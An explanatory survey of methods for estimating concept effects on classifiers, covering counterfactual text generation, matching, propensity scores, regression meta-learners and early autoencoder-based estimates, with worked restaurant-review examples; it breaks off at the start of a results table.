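# Estimating concept effects on classifiers without generative models: matching, regression and causal proxy models

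## Concept effects and the missing counterfactual input

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a text or an image, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Most text classifiers today are large neural networks, and nobody can tell from their weights why a given input led to a given output. One way to explain such a network is to estimate concept effects. A concept effect is the change in the classifier's output that would follow if one human-readable property of the input, a concept, had been different. An employer who screens applications by machine may want to compare the effect of an applicant's gender with that of work experience. A doctor may want to know how much a patient's cough contributed to a program's suggested diagnosis.

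Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, define a concept as a higher-level unit than a single word, such as sentiment, formality or topic. They also point out that if someone deleted a politician's name from a news article, a second classifier could probably still work out whom the article discusses, so the concept is more than the name.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink et al., 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, uses this review as a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." It is labelled positive for food and ambiance, negative for service and unknown for noise, which it does not mention. Its overall rating is four stars out of five. Suppose a classifier, f, predicts the star rating from the text alone, and we want to know how its output would have changed had the target concept, service, been good. That question concerns a review that the guest never wrote.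 One plausible version is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", which has five stars in the same example. But these ratings are human judgements, and service may affect the classifier's predictions more strongly than it affects people's ratings, or hardly at all, so an explanation of f must measure the effect on f's own predictions.

### Individual and average effects

Let x be the original review and f(x) the list of probabilities that f assigns to the five star ratings. Let C be the target concept, c its actual value (bad service) and c′ the new value (good service). The counterfactual input, x′, is the review that would have existed had C been c′ and everything that does not depend on C been the same. The individual concept effect, which the literature abbreviates as ICaCE, is then a subtraction:

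ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that f gives the lobster review probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20 for one to five stars, and gives the friendly-waiter version 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.60. Subtracting the first set from the second gives the effect, which is −0.01, −0.06, −0.13, −0.20 and +0.40. These differences sum to zero because each set of probabilities sums to one. The expected rating rises by 0.68 stars.

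The words "everything that does not depend on C" matter when one concept influences another. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) discuss a patient's message to a doctor that mentions a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. A heavy cough can cause a sore throat, so in the counterfactual message with a milder cough, the throat may be better too. Keeping the sore throat unchanged measures only the cough's direct effect and leaves out its effect through the sore throat. This complication does not arise in the restaurant example, because its causal model has no arrows between food, service, ambiance and noise.

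The definition also does not always pick out a single text. The same guest could have written many different reviews after the same dinner with a polite waiter. Abraham and colleagues therefore hold the dining experience fixed and take the expected output of f over the reviews that could have followed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use texts that a language model writes from known settings. They can also fix the writer's persona and the outline of the text, which leaves exactly one counterfactual text for each change.

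The average concept effect, CaCE, is the older of the two quantities. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced it for image classifiers. In the notation used here it reads:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

E is the expected value over all inputs X. The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention. Here, do(C = c′) describes a world in which someone makes the service good in every restaurant, whatever it would otherwise have been. Without the "do", the expression would describe only reviews where the service happened to be good.

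Averaging the individual effects over many pairs of original and counterfactual texts gives an estimate of the average effect. Abraham and colleagues did this with human-edited reviews for BERT, a language model they had trained to predict star ratings. Changing service from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, and the same change in noise raised it by 0.75. The change in service raised human ratings by only 0.98 stars.

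An average also depends on which inputs enter it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They found that a property's effect among answers that already have it can differ substantially from its effect among answers that lack it. Toker and colleagues treat the average effect as the target for a global explanation, which covers the whole data distribution, and the individual effect as the target for a local explanation of a single output. Abraham and colleagues prioritize the individual effect, arguing that people mostly want to know why a model produced its output for an actual input.

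### An input is missing, and the outcome is free

In medicine, the missing quantity is an outcome. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. The alternative treatment, not taking the drug, is known.

With a classifier f, the counterfactual input is missing. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) notes that neural networks are "fully observed, deterministic systems" but that a version of Holland's problem still arises. Anyone with access to f can easily run it on any text and will get the same output each time. If we had the review the guest would have written after a dinner with a friendly waiter, we could run f on it and subtract one output from the other to get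 the effect. We don't have that review, because the guest had only one dinner and wrote only one review. Goyal and colleagues make the same distinction for photographs: the step from image to output can be inspected, while the step from the things in the world to the image is a natural process that nobody fully understands. Toker and colleagues call the new input the textual counterfactual and f's output on it the prediction counterfactual.

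If another text stands in for x′, the estimate's error is exactly the difference between f's output on that text and f's output on x′. The stand-in therefore only needs to resemble x′ in the respects to which f reacts. The stand-in also does not depend on f, so a developer choosing between ten classifiers can use one set of stand-ins for all of them, an advantage that Gat and colleagues stress. However, f's outputs alone cannot show whether a stand-in was good. Checking an estimate requires a counterfactual produced by other means, which is why benchmarks such as the one with the lobster review exist.

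### Why a comparison of averages misleads

Subtracting f's average output on real reviews that report bad service from its average on those that report good service requires no counterfactual input. However, the result is a biased estimate of the effect of service, because good service tends to go with good food. An owner who hires capable waiters usually hires capable cooks, so the good-service reviews also contain more praise for the food, and the difference in averages includes the effect of that praise on f's output. Even a classifier that did not react to service would show a difference. The owner's care in hiring is a confounder because it influences both the target concept and the rest of the input.

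Reber and colleagues explain that the difference between the averages measures a correlation, no matter how many examples go into it. In their example, the negative texts in a data set also have more typos and sloppier formatting, so a comparison by sentiment includes the effects of spelling and layout.

Goyal and colleagues imagine street photographs in which cars and bicycles appear together with a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out barely changes its output for "bicycle", but an explanation method based on correlations can still name cars as a reason for the classification. Feder and colleagues give a news example in which this mistake would have consequences. A sentiment classifier may look politically biased because its output correlates with mentions of a certain politician, when it is actually reacting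 to the adjectives writers use about him.

The usual remedy is to compare only inputs that agree on the confounding concepts. For the effect of service, Gat and colleagues derive from the causal model that food, ambiance and noise must be held fixed, but the review's star rating must not be. Among reviews with exactly four stars, those that praise the service tend to have something else wrong with them, so comparing only those reviews would create a new link between service and the other concepts. The remedy can also account only for known concepts, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the confounders that affect a natural photograph.

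### Ways around the missing input

Researchers have tried four approaches:

- Write the input: a person or a language model edits the review so that the waiter becomes friendly, and f runs on the edited text.
- Find a real one: a search through a candidate set, a pool of real examples with the new value of the target concept, returns a match that resembles the original in other respects.
- Model the outputs: a regression predicts f's output from the concept labels, and changing the service label in the regression gives the effect.
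- Train a proxy: a second network learns to copy f on real inputs and to predict f's output on counterfactual ones.

Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as an example match for the lobster review. It has exactly the concept labels that the counterfactual input should have, but almost none of the same words.

Writing the counterfactual text is the most direct of these approaches, but in 2020 Feder and colleagues judged that producing a text that differs in only one concept was still intractable in most cases, so they altered the network's internal representation of the text instead. That objection has largely disappeared for short texts, because language models can edit a brief review fluently. In 2023, Gat and colleagues found that estimates from such rewrites were closer to the effects of human edits than estimates from any matching method they tried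 on an ordinary candidate set. The remaining reasons to avoid a generative model are more practical, and some are stronger than others.

The first obstacles to obtaining counterfactuals are cost and delay. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers 25 US cents per edit, or about 3,200 dollars for some 12,800 edits, not including checking and rating. That is a modest sum for a benchmark, but waiting for a crowdworker is impractical each time a classifier needs explaining. A language model is quicker than a crowdworker but still much slower than matching. Gat and colleagues measured about 2.5 seconds for one rewrite by ChatGPT, against 0.03 seconds for a match from their trained encoder. For a hundred reviews, the times were 245 and 0.27 seconds, a ratio of roughly 900. The gap is larger for a hundred reviews partly because the ChatGPT time is simply a hundred times the time for one rewrite,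 and parallel requests would shorten it. The difference hardly matters for a single explanation, but it does for millions of inputs or for explanations in real time.

Privacy can rule out sending a text to an outside model for rewriting. A hospital, for example, may have no right to send patients' messages to another company's server. It could pay for the hardware to run a model itself, but searching the records it already holds would also keep the messages in-house.

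A more basic worry is that edits also change things other than the target concept. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked to alter one property of a text, nearly always corrected the typos as well. If f gives more stars to reviews with fewer typos, comparing an original with its rewrite measures the effect of spelling along with the effect of service. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the property's original value, and compare the two rewrites, which both have the corrections. This requires two generated texts per input instead of one.

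Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked language models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length, and scored the result from 0, if the text changed only as requested, to 1, if it changed only in other ways. Llama 3.3 had the best median score in its family, 0.718, and an instruction to change nothing else did not solve the problem. This test is harder than turning a rude waiter into a friendly one, because difficulty and formality vary together in ordinary prose, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results show that a rewrite's fluency is not evidence that it changed only what was requested.

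Finally, a generated input may be unlike the real data. Abraham and colleagues warn that methods which perturb inputs tend to produce implausible ones unless the changes are carefully controlled, and f's output on inputs unlike those it normally receives is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to add and remove concepts in images, and they concede that the model can learn the confounding it is meant to remove. If bicycles mostly appear alongside cars in its training data, it may draw cars when asked for a bicycle. Toker and colleagues suspect a related weakness in text, where a language model's rewrite imitates what a human editor would do and may not reflect how the data arise.

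A match is at least a review that a real guest wrote. But that guest ate pizza, came on a different evening and wrote in a different style, and any of these differences may affect f's output.

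## Matching and regression in statistics, 1970s to 2019

When researchers cannot assign a drug or a job-training course at random, they compare each person who received it with a similar person who did not, but some differences always remain. William Cochran and Donald Rubin were writing about the errors from these imperfect matches by 1973, long before matching was used to explain classifiers. In their terms, the treatment is the target concept, the outcome is f's output, and the covariates (background variables on which people may differ) are the other concepts and features of the text.

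Most of the methods assume unconfoundedness and overlap. Unconfoundedness means that, among inputs with the same covariates, those with the new value of the target concept do not differ systematically from the others in anything else that affects the outcome. Overlap means that both values of the target concept occur at every combination of covariates.

### Exact matching in a small example

Take a classifier whose inner workings we know. Let F be the food and S the service in a restaurant review, each +1 if good and −1 if bad, and let f return a single expected star rating:

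f = 3 + 0.9F + 0.5S

Half of the reviews report good food, half report good service, and the two agree in 80% of reviews. This gives four kinds of review. The last column of the table shows the outputs of a second classifier, which has an extra term, 0.3FS, and will matter for regression.

| Food | Service | Share of reviews | f | f with 0.3FS added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40% | 4.4 | 4.7 |
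| good | bad | 10% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| bad | good | 10% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| bad | bad | 40% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Changing the food from bad to good raises f by 1.8 stars, whatever the service. But f averages 4.2 stars on good-food reviews and 1.8 on bad-food reviews, a difference of 2.4. The extra 0.6 comes from service, which is good in 80% of good-food reviews and 20% of bad-food reviews.

Exact matching removes this excess in three steps:

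1. Take a bad-food review and note its service.
2. Collect the good-food reviews in the candidate set that have the same service.
3. Average f over them and subtract f's output on the original review.

This gives 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8 for a review with bad service and 4.4 − 2.6 = 1.8 for one with good service. The average over all reviews, in both directions, is the average concept effect, which is also 1.8.

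King and Nielsen (2019) point out in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* that this estimator is unbiased under the two assumptions, but that real data rarely contain an exact match for every unit. Four concepts with three possible values each produce 81 combinations, some of which will be rare. Almost no two reviews match exactly on a continuous variable such as average sentence length.

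### Nearest neighbours and the bias they bring

Nearest-neighbour matching accepts candidates that are merely close. The analyst ranks all candidates with the new value of the target concept by the distance between their covariates and those of the input x, keeps the closest K, and calls them m₁ to m_K. The estimate is

estimated ICaCE(x) = (1/K) · [f(m₁) + … + f(m_K)] − f(x)

Gat and colleagues use the same average for text classifiers and call it top-K matching.

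The distance can be Euclidean or, as is also common, Mahalanobis, which adjusts for the variables' different scales and the correlations between them. In coarsened exact matching, the analyst sorts each variable into bins, such as short, medium and long reviews, and requires matches to fall into the same bins. King and Nielsen insist that analysts should scale the variables by their importance for the outcome, whichever method they use. For a classifier f, a variable's importance depends on how much it affects f's output. If the distance gives service and noise equal weight, a match with the wrong service counts as no worse than one with the wrong noise level, even if noise hardly affects f's output.

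Suppose a quarter of the reviews with bad food and bad service are wrongly matched to reviews with good service. Each wrong match gives an estimate of 4.4 − 1.6 = 2.8, which is one star too high. Reviews with bad food and bad service make up 80% of the bad-food reviews, so the error affects one bad-food review in five and raises the average estimate for bad-food reviews from 1.8 to 2.0. A larger sample with the same share of wrong matches would still give 2.0.

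With continuous covariates, the mismatches shrink as the candidate set grows, because closer neighbours become available. Abadie and Imbens (2006) derived the rates in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*. With N units and k continuous matching variables, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k). If outcomes change smoothly with the covariates, the bias shrinks at least that fast, but in general no faster than N^(−2/k). Ordinary sampling error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it for any k. With ten matching variables, halving the bias can take between 32 and 1,024 times as much data.

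For three variables spread evenly over a cube of side 1, King and Nielsen quote an expected distance of 0.554 · n^(−1/3) to the nearest of n points. With 1,000 candidates, this distance is about 0.055, and halving it requires 8,000 candidates.

The estimator still converges on the true average effect, however many variables there are, but its bias may outweigh the sampling error. A confidence interval that ignores the bias is then too narrow and centred in the wrong place. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) puts the threshold at more than two covariates in the worst case, even with a single match per unit. *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects* (2025) derives the same N^(−1/k) term for effects within subgroups, where it again dominates when there are many variables.

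Abadie and Imbens (2004), in a draft of the same paper, note that discrete covariates with finitely many values do not slow the rate, although they can cause the same kind of bias in small samples. Concept labels are discrete, so the slow rates apply mainly to matching on continuous descriptions of a text, such as the several hundred numbers a neural network uses to represent it. Even there, the theorem is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the data fill all k dimensions, and representations of real texts probably do not.

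The candidate set can also be much larger than the set of inputs that need explaining. For effects averaged over those inputs only, Abadie and Imbens show that the bias becomes negligible if the number of candidates grows faster than the number of inputs raised to the power k/2. With four continuous variables (k = 4), candidates must grow faster than the square of the number of inputs. This requires many candidates, though unlabelled text is easy to collect.

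### Correcting a match with a regression

Instead of searching for closer matches, an analyst can correct for the known differences. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, proposed such a correction, proved that it restores the usual N^(−1/2) rate, and applied it to data from an American job-training programme, the National Supported Work demonstration. The analyst fits a regression among the units with the new value of the target concept, uses it to predict how much the mismatch changes the outcome, and removes that amount:

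corrected output = f(m) + μ̂(c′, z) − μ̂(c′, z_m)

Here z stands for the covariates of the original input, z_m for those of the match, and μ̂ for the regression's prediction.

In the example, a review with bad food and bad service is matched to one with good food and good service, for which f returns 4.4. The regression estimates that bad service lowers the output for good-food reviews by one star, so the corrected output is 3.4 and the estimated effect is 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8, which is correct. The correction also works for the second classifier, where the match's output is 4.7 and bad service lowers the output for good-food reviews by 1.6 stars. The estimate is then 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2, the true effect for such a review.

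The correction depends on the quality of its regression. *Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance* (2019) stresses that the faster rate requires a correctly specified outcome model. However, the regression only has to adjust for the difference between an input and its match, not estimate the whole effect, so a poor regression does little damage when that difference is small.

### How many matches to use

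Matching to a single nearest neighbour gives the smallest bias, because every further match is at least as far away, but using more matches reduces the influence of any one candidate's peculiarities.

Suppose the candidate set holds 100 reviews in the proportions of the table, so that ten combine good food with bad service. For a review that criticises both, K = 10 uses exactly these ten and gives an estimate of 1.8. With K = 20, the other ten matches must come from reviews with good service, each of which gives 2.8, and the estimate rises to 2.3. The right K depends on how many close matches each input has, and inputs with unusual combinations of concepts have the fewest.

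Using a large number of matches, K, improves the estimate of an average effect only a little. With one continuous covariate, Abadie and Imbens find that the variance of the estimate exceeds the lowest achievable variance by a fraction less than 1/(2K), which is under 50% for one match and under 10% for five. The gain for a single input follows a different formula, derived in the last part of this section.

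### Poor overlap

If food and service agreed in 98% of reviews instead of 80%, a set of 1,000 would contain 490 reviews that criticise both and only ten with good food and bad service. Each of those ten would have to serve as a match for about 49 of the 490. If one of the ten were unusual, such as a joke, it would affect about 49 estimates.

Abadie and Imbens's variance formula accounts for this reuse. In an average over all units with one match each, a unit's chance deviation has a weight of 1 plus the number of times the unit serves as a match. A unit that serves 49 times therefore has a weight of 50, compared with 2 for a unit that serves once. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation* shows that this concentration of weight on a few observations can persist in large samples when the number of matches is fixed.

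With no overlap at all, exact matching fails visibly because step 2 returns an empty set. Nearest-neighbour matching always returns something, so its failure is easier to miss. In the example, it would return reviews with good service and give an estimated effect of 2.8. Many analysts discard inputs that have no acceptable match, which King and Nielsen consider legitimate as long as the analysts state which inputs the remaining average describes. But someone who wants to know why f gave a particular review a low rating cannot discard that review.

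### Propensity scores, and the case against them

Because close neighbours are hard to find in many dimensions, Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin suggested in 1983 that analysts compare a single number. The propensity score is the probability that a unit has the new value of the target concept, given its covariates:

e(z) = P(C = c′ | Z = z)

Analysts usually estimate the propensity score with a logistic regression and pair units with similar scores. They often drop pairs whose scores differ by more than a chosen limit, called the caliper. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if comparing units with equal covariates removes the confounding, then comparing units with equal scores removes it too. In the example, the score for good food is 0.8 when the service is good and 0.2 when it is bad, so matching on the score is the same as matching on service.

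With text, the score has to come from the other concepts alone. The whole review shows whether the guest liked the food, so a score computed from it would be near 0 or 1 for almost every review, leaving hardly any overlap.

King and Nielsen counted more than 141,000 scholarly articles that use or mention propensity-score matching, and they argue that it often makes the treated and control groups less alike. They compare two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, the researcher assigns treatment by coin toss, so the groups' covariates match only on average. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher first pairs people who have the same covariates and then tosses a coin within each pair, so the groups' covariates match exactly. Mahalanobis and coarsened exact matching approximate the blocked experiment. Propensity-score matching approximates only the completely randomised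 one, since two people can have the same score and very different covariates.

Once the propensity scores are well balanced, tightening the caliper increases imbalance, because choosing pairs by score is then the same as discarding units at random with respect to everything the score leaves out. King and Nielsen call this the propensity score paradox. They illustrate it with two perfectly balanced groups, each containing one man and one woman. Removing one person at random from each group creates a 50% chance that a man remains in one and a woman in the other, so random discarding increases the expected imbalance.

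They tested the claim on simulated data with two covariates and a true effect of 2, running 512 different regressions on each matched sample. As the calipers became stricter, the 512 estimates at first moved closer together under both methods. The estimates kept converging under Mahalanobis matching, but after a point they diverged sharply under propensity-score matching. A researcher who picks a favourite among widely differing estimates introduces bias even if each regression is unbiased.

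The pattern also appeared in two published studies and in nearly all of more than 20 unpublished data sets. One published study examined civic education in Kenya, with 3,141 survey responses, and the other examined sudden cuts in foreign aid, with 2,627 country-years. In the Kenyan data, one-to-one propensity-score matching left the groups less balanced than they were before matching.

King and Nielsen's case against propensity score matching has limits, several of which they state themselves. They accept Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem, and they exempt other uses of the score, such as weighting or sorting units into strata. Matching on the score can also improve badly imbalanced data, provided the analyst stops early. Defenders can answer the charge of inefficiency by pointing to a well-developed theory for average effects. In *Matching on the Estimated Propensity Score*, Abadie and Imbens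 (2016) derived the estimator's large-sample distribution, including the variance adjustment needed because the score is itself an estimate. An analyst who follows this theory and fixes the specification in advance avoids much of the bias that comes from choosing among results.

That defence does not extend to individual effects. The example can be extended to include ambiance, with a 50% chance of good food whenever one of service and ambiance is good and the other is bad. A bad-food review with bad service and good ambiance then has the same propensity score as a good-food review with good service and bad ambiance, and pairing them gives an estimate of 2.8. The opposite pairing matches a bad-food review that praises the service with a good-food review that criticises it, and gives 3.4 − 2.6 = 0.8. If both pairings are equally common, the average is 1.8 and the theorem holds, but each individual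 estimate is wrong by one star.

### Regression and the S-Learner

Regression adjustment replaces the search for similar units with a formula that predicts the outcome. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, gave the simplest version its current name, S-Learner, with S for "single". For a classifier it works as follows:

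1. Run f on many real inputs and record its outputs together with all the concept labels.
2. Fit one regression, μ̂, that predicts f's output from the labels, with the target concept as an ordinary variable among the others.
3. For an input with target value c and other labels z, report μ̂(c′, z) − μ̂(c, z).

*Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces the idea to marketing research and to epidemiology, where James Robins introduced it in 1986 under the name g-computation.

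In the example, a regression with one coefficient for food and one for service recovers f exactly and gives 1.8 stars as the effect of food. It doesn't need a match for every review because it assumes that food has the same effect at every level of service. That assumption is false for the second classifier, where the term 0.3FS means that good food adds 2.4 stars when the service is good and 1.2 when it is bad. The additive regression estimates 1.8 in both cases.

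The estimate of 1.8 is the correct average effect over all reviews, because half of them have good service. But most bad-food reviews also have bad service, and the true average among bad-food reviews is only 1.44. For each individual review, 1.8 is wrong by 0.6. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that the remedy for a linear S-Learner is to add interaction terms or use a nonlinear model. With a term for every combination of labels, the S-Learner predicts the average output over all reviews with the same labels, which makes it equivalent to exact matching with all available matches.

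Poor overlap hides such mistakes. Suppose no reviews in the data combine good food with bad service. The second classifier's outputs on the other three kinds of review are 4.7, 2.3 and 1.9, and an additive regression fits them perfectly. But it predicts 4.3 for the missing kind, which gives an effect of food of 2.4 when service is bad, twice the true value.

A flexible regression may also leave out the target concept, because the fitting procedure gives it no special role. Künzel and colleagues observed that the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and random forests, which average many decision trees, can ignore the treatment completely, which biases the estimate toward zero. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) still lists this as the method's limitation.

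A decision tree limited to one split would split the example's reviews on food, which produces the largest difference in output. It would estimate an effect of 2.4 for food, the confounded figure, and 0 for service, whose true effect is one star. Omitting one concept can therefore also exaggerate the effect of another.

The usual alternative is the T-Learner, with T for "two", which fits one regression to units with the old value and another to units with the new value, then subtracts their predictions. It always uses the target concept, and in the example it finds both 2.4 and 1.2, but each regression has less data. In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the T-Learner did especially well when the two groups followed unrelated patterns, and the S-Learner when the effect was zero in many places. *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020) likewise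 predicts that the S-Learner will do well when the effect has a simple form.

Künzel and colleagues proposed a third method, the X-Learner, for cases where one group is much larger than the other. It predicts only each unit's missing outcome, takes the difference between that prediction and the known outcome, and fits another regression to these differences.

The choice of learner hardly matters when there is plenty of data and few variables. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment on about 229,000 American voters, some of whom had received a letter threatening to tell their neighbours whether they voted. With seven covariates, the S-Learner's and T-Learner's estimates had a correlation of 0.99. When they simulated smaller samples from the same data, both the S-Learner and the X-Learner beat the T-Learner. A set of reviews with concept labels also has few variables, but it is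 usually much smaller than the voter data.

### When a regression on a model's outputs is causal

Regressing f's outputs on features of its inputs describes a pattern in data, and it takes further assumptions to read an effect from it. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, approached the question through the partial dependence plot, a popular tool for explaining predictive models that the statistician Jerome Friedman invented. To draw one for the variable C, the analyst sets C to a value c′ in every row of the data, leaves the other variables as they are, and averages the model's predictions, g:

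partial dependence at c′ = (1/N) · [g(c′, z₁) + … + g(c′, z_N)]

Zhao and Hastie observed that this is the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the average outcome under an intervention:

E[Y | do(C = c′)] = Σ_z E[Y | C = c′, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

In the example, setting the food to good in every review gives an output of 4.4 for half the reviews and 3.4 for the other half, an average of 3.9. Setting it to bad gives an average of 2.1, so the difference is 1.8. The raw averages, 4.2 for good food and 1.8 for bad, are different because they weight the two levels of service 80 to 20 instead of equally. An S-Learner's average effect is the difference between two averages like 3.9 and 2.1, which are points on the partial dependence plot of its regression.

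The formulas agree, but Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal interpretation: a model that predicts well, domain knowledge in the form of a causal diagram, and a suitable way to visualise the result. The diagram has to show that the other variables include all the confounders and are not influenced by the target variable. The data cannot confirm either condition, so the causal interpretation depends mostly on domain knowledge.

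Zhao and Hastie asked about effects in the world, such as whether changing some variable would change house prices. To find an effect on the output of a model f that takes a table of numbers, one can change an entry and run f again. This is an intervention on f, so confounding among the data cannot distort the result. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot then shows the natural direct effect, such as the effect of a milder cough when the sore throat is unchanged. The total effect also requires a causal model of the inputs.

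Concept effects are harder to estimate for a text classifier f, because its input is text, which the concept labels summarise incompletely. Changing a label in an S-Learner changes the regression's input, not f's. The resulting estimate is an effect on f only if the labels cover every confounder, the regression has the right form and the data overlap. Even an analyst who can run f without limit must defend the same assumptions as an epidemiologist, because she cannot directly set the value of a concept such as service in a review.

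### The error of a match for one input

With a match m standing in for x′, the error for a single input is f(m) − f(x′). Two averages split this error into parts with different remedies. Let μ(c′, z) be f's average output over real texts with target value c′ and other labels z. Let ν(c′, z) be its average output over the counterfactual versions of texts like x, which in reality have the value c and the labels z. If the match has the labels z_m, then

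f(m) − f(x′) = [μ(c′, z_m) − μ(c′, z)] + [μ(c′, z) − ν(c′, z)] + [e_m − e_x′]

where e_m = f(m) − μ(c′, z_m) and e_x′ = f(x′) − ν(c′, z) are the amounts by which the two texts depart from their averages. The equation holds exactly, since the averages cancel.

The first bracket is the label error, which arises when the match differs from the input in a labelled concept other than the target. When a bad-service review is matched with a good-service one, this error is one star. Exact matching makes the error zero, and regression can correct it.

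The second bracket is the hidden-feature error, which arises when real texts with the new value also differ in some unlabelled respect. Suppose f adds 0.4 stars for any mention of wine, and 60% of good-food reviews mention wine but only 10% of bad-food reviews do, because expensive restaurants have better cooks. A better dish would not have made a cheap restaurant expensive, so only 10% of the counterfactual reviews would mention wine. But 60% of the matches do, and this difference of 50 percentage points adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 stars to the estimate. Neither matching on every label nor using a larger candidate set reduces this error.

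The remaining term, e_m − e_x′, is the chance error, which comes from differences between individual texts, such as one guest writing curtly and another telling a family story. If the analyst picks the match at random among texts with the right labels, the chance error averages zero.

Abadie and Imbens similarly divide the error in an estimated average effect into a bias from mismatched covariates, a weighted sum of residuals, and a term for the difference between the sample and the population. They include no term for hidden features because they assume unconfoundedness.

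Averaging over many inputs removes most of the chance error from the estimated average concept effect. If e_m and e_x′ are independent and each has variance s², the chance error has variance 2s² for one input with one match and 2s²/N for the average over N inputs with different matches. If s is half a star, the typical chance error is 0.71 stars for one review and 0.02 stars for the average over 1,000. The error falls more slowly if the same matches are reused often. Averaging does not reduce the label error or the hidden-feature error if each has the same sign in most reviews, as both do in the examples above.

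An individual concept effect involves only one input, so the analyst can average only over matches. With K independent matches, the variance of their mean departure is s²/K, but f's unknown output on the counterfactual input still departs from its own average by e_x′, which contributes s² however many matches there are. The total is

variance of the chance error = s² + s²/K = s² · (1 + 1/K)

The error variance is 2s² with one match and approaches s² as the number of matches grows, so averaging over more matches can at most halve it. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few matches. With s at half a star, the typical error falls from 0.71 stars with one match to 0.55 with five and 0.52 with ten, and it never falls below 0.50.

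The same factor is implicit in Abadie and Imbens's method for estimating variances, where the variance of a unit's estimated effect includes the unit's own residual variance plus 1/K of its matches' residual variance. *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations* (2019) describes the corresponding situation in economics, where a policy affects a handful of regions and hundreds of others can serve as comparisons. As the number of comparison regions grows, the estimator becomes unbiased, but it does not converge to the true effect because the errors of the few treated regions never average out.

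An S-Learner has a different chance error because it subtracts one prediction from another and does not use f's actual output on x. Even a perfect regression has the chance error e_x − e_x′, where e_x is how far the original text departs from the average for its labels. The same guest wrote x and would have written x′, presumably in much the same style, so the two departures should be similar and partly cancel. If their correlation is r, the variance is 2s²(1 − r). A well-specified S-Learner should therefore have lower variance than a single random match whenever r is positive, and lower variance than the average of any number of random matches when r exceeds one half. Its hidden-feature error is the same as an exact match's.

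Künzel and colleagues show that any method that uses only covariates also has a minimum expected error. The expected squared error for one unit is the variance of individual effects among units with the same covariates, plus the squared error in estimating their average effect. A better estimator reduces only the second term. In medicine, the minimum often can't be lowered, because the patient's other outcome can no longer be observed. For a classifier, the minimum applies to methods that use only the labels, but the analyst also has the full text of x.

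The limit of s² also assumes that matches are random apart from their labels. A match that shares the original's tone, length and choice of details tends to differ from its average in the same direction as the counterfactual text. If the correlation between the two differences is 0.6, one such match leaves a variance of 2s²(1 − 0.6) = 0.8s², less than the s² left by infinitely many random matches.

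## First estimates of concept effects on classifiers, 2019 to 2021

When Goyal and colleagues introduced the average concept effect in 2019, most methods for explaining a classifier scored individual pixels or words. A few scored concepts, but they measured association rather than causal effect. To show how scores based on association mislead, Goyal and colleagues needed images in which they could change a concept exactly.

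Goyal and colleagues' simplest images contain a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. Recolouring a bar gives the exact counterfactual input, so the true effect of colour on the classifier f is known. They confounded colour with class by making most horizontal bars red and most vertical bars green. With a 90% to 10% split, f still learned to ignore colour, and the true effect was zero. With a 99% to 1% split, the true effect was 0.58 out of a maximum of 1.

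In a second data set, they pasted a fixed object, such as a dog, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because f easily confuses them. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the object did not affect f's predictions.

### ConExp and the autoencoder

The baseline, which they called ConExp for "conditional expectation", is the plain comparison of averages:

ConExp(c → c′) = average of f(x) where C = c′ − average of f(x) where C = c

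Their own method generates the missing images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Both networks also receive the concept and class labels, so the decoder can generate the same bar in red or green.

One version of the method, the decoder estimate, draws a random code q, decodes it with each value of the concept, and averages the difference over many codes:

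estimated CaCE = average over q of [f(D(q, C = 1)) − f(D(q, C = 0))]

D is the decoder. The other version, the encoder–decoder estimate, encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares f's outputs on the two images. This also gives an effect for each individual image.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | ConExp | Decoder | Encoder–decoder |
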